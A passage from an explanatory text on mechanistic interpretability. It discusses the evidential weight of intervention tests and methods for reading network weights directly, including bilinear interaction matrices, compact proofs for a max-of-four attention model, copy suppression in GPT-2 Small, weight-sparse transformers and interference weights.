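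In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the genuine direction. The problem may therefore be uncommon in practice, although their check often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

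If an intervention produces a different output from the one a claim predicts, the claim or the set-up must be wrong in some way. A matching output does not rule out other claims that predict the same output. For example, interventions on permutation networks produced the changes predicted by the coset explanation, but networks that cannot use cosets responded in the same way.

The three-digit addition test has this weakness if it is run only once. The answer 12 fits a location that holds $x+y$, but also fits one that holds $x+z$ or $y+z$, because each digit in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Taking the activation from (2, 4, 7) instead gives 9, 11 and 12 respectively, so a single run can distinguish the three possibilities.

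Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between passing and failing a test. Suppose the predicted result has a 95% probability if a claim is true and a 60% probability if a rival explanation is true. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A pass is strong evidence only if the result would be unlikely under every serious rival.

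An intervention test is less likely to surprise researchers if they search for a location or direction that passes it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough map from activations to variables can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a network takes a majority vote among five identical components. The claim that only three of them matter passes path patching perfectly, because those three always decide the vote.

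A failed test does not always refute the claim either. The claim may be right about the quantity but wrong about its location, the replacement may have disrupted something unrelated, or a backup mechanism may have hidden the effect. A researcher has to rule out these explanations before rejecting the claim.

### Turning a readout story into a test

Suppose that a network adds three digits, and on the input (1, 2, 3) the logit lens shows "3" at an earlier location. It is tempting to conclude that the network has added 1 and 2. The following steps turn that story into a claim that an experiment could refute:

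1. Name the location, the quantity and its use. Here the claim is that this location holds $x+y$ and that the network uses it to compute the answer.
2. List rivals that would give the same reading. The location could hold a copy of $z$, or the network could ignore what it holds.
3. Choose an intervention for which the rivals predict different outputs. With the activation from (2, 4, 7), the answer should be 9 if the location holds $x+y$, 10 if it holds $z$, and 6 if the network ignores it.
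4. Take replacement values from real runs, and repeat the test with several of them. If the effect might come from a counterweight, vary the strength of the change as well.
5. Decide in advance which results would refute the claim, and run controls. For a trained direction, these should include patching the whole component and patching the direction without its disconnected part.
6. If the output does not change, check for compensation by holding later components fixed or by removing suspected backups too.
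7. If the claim passes, test it again on inputs that played no part in finding the location or training the direction.

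## Reading all the weights instead of only the last ones

The full weights determine the result of every intervention, so the earlier weights in principle contain the evidence missing from the readout. For example, the early weights of the two parity networks are enough to work out that one counts and the other stores patterns.

Calculating the results one input at a time is the same as running the network, though. Reading the weights is an alternative only if it gives a description that covers many inputs at once and is much shorter than a list of results. This is hard even for very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The researchers wrote at the time that they did not think the field was close to fully understanding these networks.

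### What stands in the way

If every step in a network were linear, we could multiply all the matrices together and read the result as a single table from inputs to logits. But a layer of ReLU neurons is linear only for a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons. The 512 neurons of the small addition network have $2^{512}$ conceivable patterns, but at most 12,769 can occur because the network has only that many inputs. A list of the weights doesn't directly show which patterns occur.

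A network also has too many routes through it to read one by one. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each layer a route can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, so there are $13^{12}$ (about 23 trillion) routes before counting the MLPs.

Superposition is another obstacle. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and a single weight contributes to many unrelated connections.

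Researchers have had the most success in reading weights where at least one of these obstacles is absent.

### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a type of layer that has no threshold. As in the Llama and Gemma models, each neuron has two input vectors, $g_j$ and $u_j$, but its activation is simply the product $(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x)$. If $k_{cj}$ is the entry of the neuron-to-logit map for output $c$ and neuron $j$, the layer adds

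$$\ell_c = \sum_j k_{cj}\,(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x) = x^T Q_c\, x, \qquad Q_c = \sum_j k_{cj}\, g_j u_j^T$$

to the logit for $c$. The matrix $Q_c$ is called the interaction matrix. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the amount that the product $x_a x_b$ adds to the logit. One row of the readout provides the coefficients $k_{cj}$, and the input weights provide everything else.

Since $x_a x_b$ equals $x_b x_a$, only the sum of the entries $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ matters, and we can replace $Q_c$ by the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(Q_c + Q_c^T)$ without changing the logit. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

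$$\ell_c = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector has as many coordinates as the input, so it is itself an input pattern. An input that resembles $v_i$ raises the logit if $\lambda_i$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda_i$ is negative. Because the dot product with $v_i$ is squared, an input that resembles $-v_i$ has the same effect.

Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 when a sentence contains "not", that $x_2$ is 1 when it contains a negative word such as "bad", and that a neuron multiplies the two. The symmetric matrix is

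$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the formula becomes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If only one of the words is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. After a negation, it promotes positive words if the context is negative. The interaction matrix for this feature had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An approximation using only their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's real activation on inputs where the feature was active. They chose this circuit because it was so clear, but two-eigenvector approximations also had correlations above 0.75 for most of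 the features they tested in three models.

The patterns are easiest to recognise in a network that classifies handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors look like the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two look like the bottom part. The network had 512 eigenvalues per digit, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In networks trained without regularisation, the patterns also showed that the networks relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to design a mask that would make the network misread digits, without having to run the network. The mask worked, which is good evidence that they had read the weights correctly.

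The derivation requires a bilinear layer, but most language models use other activation functions. Bilinear layers perform nearly as well, so this limitation is partly a matter of design choice. A more serious limitation is that the method needs an output direction to start from. In a shallow network, the rows of $W_U$ are the obvious choice. For the language models, Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders trained on activations. They could read how the layer builds each feature from the weights, but they needed data to find the features.

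### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

A network with one attention head and no MLP has only two routes from its inputs to its logits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

Apart from small terms for position, the head's weights reduce to two 64-by-64 tables. The query-key table combines the embedding with the head's query and key weights, and shows how much the last position attends to each number. The output-value table combines the embedding with the head's value and output weights and the unembedding matrix, and shows what each attended number adds to each logit.

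In the query-key table, the score rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number increases by one, and it hardly depends on the number in the last position. After the softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. For the input (5, 12, 19, 20), the head gives about 77% of its attention to 20 and 23% to 19. In the output-value table, nearly every number raises its own logit the most. The head therefore finds the largest number by attending to it and copying it.

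Gross and colleagues turned this reading into proofs of a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs, and compared the computation each proof needed:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
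| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on inputs that mix those simpler ones. The method uses little more than the network's architecture, yet it cuts the computation by a factor of about four million.

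The third method uses the interpretation itself. Since attention depends almost entirely on size, Gross and colleagues could group numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case within each group. The bound for the whole network adds up several worst cases that can never occur together. When they approximated each matrix in the query-key product separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a real network.

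For these networks, a person can read the algorithm from the weights and prove something about every input. But the algorithm is very simple, and the proofs lost almost 30 percentage points of accuracy when they relied on the interpretation. Wu and colleagues used the same approach for permutations, where the guarantees also varied widely between networks.

### When a head suppresses a word

The same two tables can explain part of a larger model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

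To read this from the weights, they built two matrices with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_U W_{OV} E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{QK} E.$$

$W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are products of the head's own weights. $E$ contains a vector for each token, taken after the model's first MLP instead of from the plain embedding, because later layers of GPT-2 Small rely more on that MLP's output.

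Each column of the first matrix contains the amounts the head adds to every logit when it attends to a particular token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own entry was among the ten most negative of the 50,257 entries in its column. This shows that the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, but it doesn't show when the head attends to them.

In the second matrix, rows stand for tokens the model is currently predicting, and columns stand for tokens earlier in the text. The matrix uses $W_U$ to describe what the head reads instead of what it outputs, which is unusual. This assumes that a prediction appears in the residual stream along the predicted token's row of $W_U$. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry was in the column for the same token, so the head tends to attend to a token when the model is about to repeat it.

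McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head just matches similar tokens, a simpler explanation that is possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When they replaced $W_U$ in the second matrix with $E$, the matches became much weaker.

They then tested the account on real text by removing everything from the head's output except copy suppression. They kept only the output that came from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next words, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities. Restricting the tokens alone preserved 95.2%.

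That test took the head's attention from the running model. When McDougall and colleagues instead calculated the attention using only the part of the stream along each token's row of $W_U$, they preserved 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two constants for each token raised this to 61%. The query-key weights correctly show what triggers the head, but something else in the stream also affects how strongly it responds, and the researchers do not know what it is.

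### Networks in which most weights are zero

Another approach is to train networks whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to follow. Their circuits are simpler than those of ordinary models. But for a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser worsens the model's predictions. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that they are unlikely to match the best ordinary ones.

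In July 2026 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one can explain the remaining weights one at a time. For each weight they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those passages to a language model, which writes short computer programs that try to pick out the places where the weight matters.
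3. Remove the weight everywhere except where a program says it matters, and measure how much of the damage disappears.

If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss in step 3, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A good description has a recovery near 1, and restoring the weight only where the description does not apply should recover almost nothing. The score is the worse of these two results, with 1 as the ideal and 0.75 as the pass mark. Descriptions that cover more than half of all positions don't count. This table shows the share of nonzero weights that reliably passed on ten fresh samples of text:

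| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers. The neuron's activation alone would not show this division.

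Another weight in that model stops it from closing a quotation too early. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed descriptions to use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, which is worse than choosing positions at random. A quotation mark in Python looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the current token alone. When descriptions could also use the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The weight's role is simple only in relation to context that other parts of the network have to supply.

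These descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method also depends on ablation and a lot of text, so it doesn't replace either. Some weights may have failed only because the short programs could not express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

For ordinary models, individual weights are probably the wrong unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are needed for each input. During training, they removed the pieces that seemed unnecessary for an input, in the combinations that changed the output most, to make sure that the remaining pieces preserved it. They understood the pieces well enough to edit the model's predictions about emotions by hand. This method also uses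 data, because which pieces are necessary depends on the input.

### Interference weights

Superposition causes a problem even if we know every feature. When features share dimensions, the connections between them do too, and some connections exist only because the network had too few dimensions to avoid them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights.

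Their simplest model squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

The matrix $U = W^T W$ contains the effective connection from each feature to every other. Ideally it would be the identity matrix, so that each feature is connected only to itself. Suppose there are three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart and $b = 0$. Then

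$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The six negative connections in $U$ seem to make each feature suppress the other two, and they do affect the output when features are active together, but not when only one is active. For the input $(1, 0, 0)$, the product is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so the output is exactly right. For the input $(1, 1, 0)$, the output is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so the same connections halve both active features. The weights in $U$ don't show how often features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes the same point about measures based only on the angles between features, which treat an overlap the same way whether the two features often occur together or never do.

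Olah and colleagues consider two ways to separate interference from real connections. One compares the weights with those the network would have if it were large enough to avoid interference. The other is an ablation that removes one connection at a time and measures the change in average loss over the data. A connection counts as interference if removing it does not increase that loss.

Ignoring small weights is an unreliable shortcut. In a more realistic version of the toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the ranges of values for real and interfering connections overlapped. Measuring every connection properly is impractical for a large model, because ten million features have $10^{14}$ possible pairs.

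The problem also occurs in a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". They examined the direct route from the last token to the logits, the product $W_U W_E$, which Elhage and colleagues used to read off which tokens tend to follow which. On this route, "IN" promotes "utions" most strongly, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other routes lower the logit of "utions" enough that this connection rarely affects the prediction, and when it does, it makes the prediction worse.

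Turner and colleagues wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. They then estimated how much each connection affects the output probabilities on real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing the connections with the smallest weights instead raised it much more. Large weights can still be informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the expected tokens, and those weights improved the predictions.

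Even after this filtering, tens of millions of connections remain, more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample of all connections, almost half improved the model's predictions at least slightly. Turner and colleagues therefore think that removing interference will not be enough, and that describing the network will require a better set of features.

The full weights determine the effect of "IN" on "utions" for every possible input, so in principle one could calculate that effect from the weights instead of intervening on a running network. But how much the connection matters to the model's ordinary behaviour depends on which inputs occur, and finding that out requires a sample of realistic inputs, which the weights do not contain.

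Which inputs are realistic also depends on the research question. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but they are not fully convinced. A researcher studying how a network could behave on unusual inputs would have to include these weights in the analysis.
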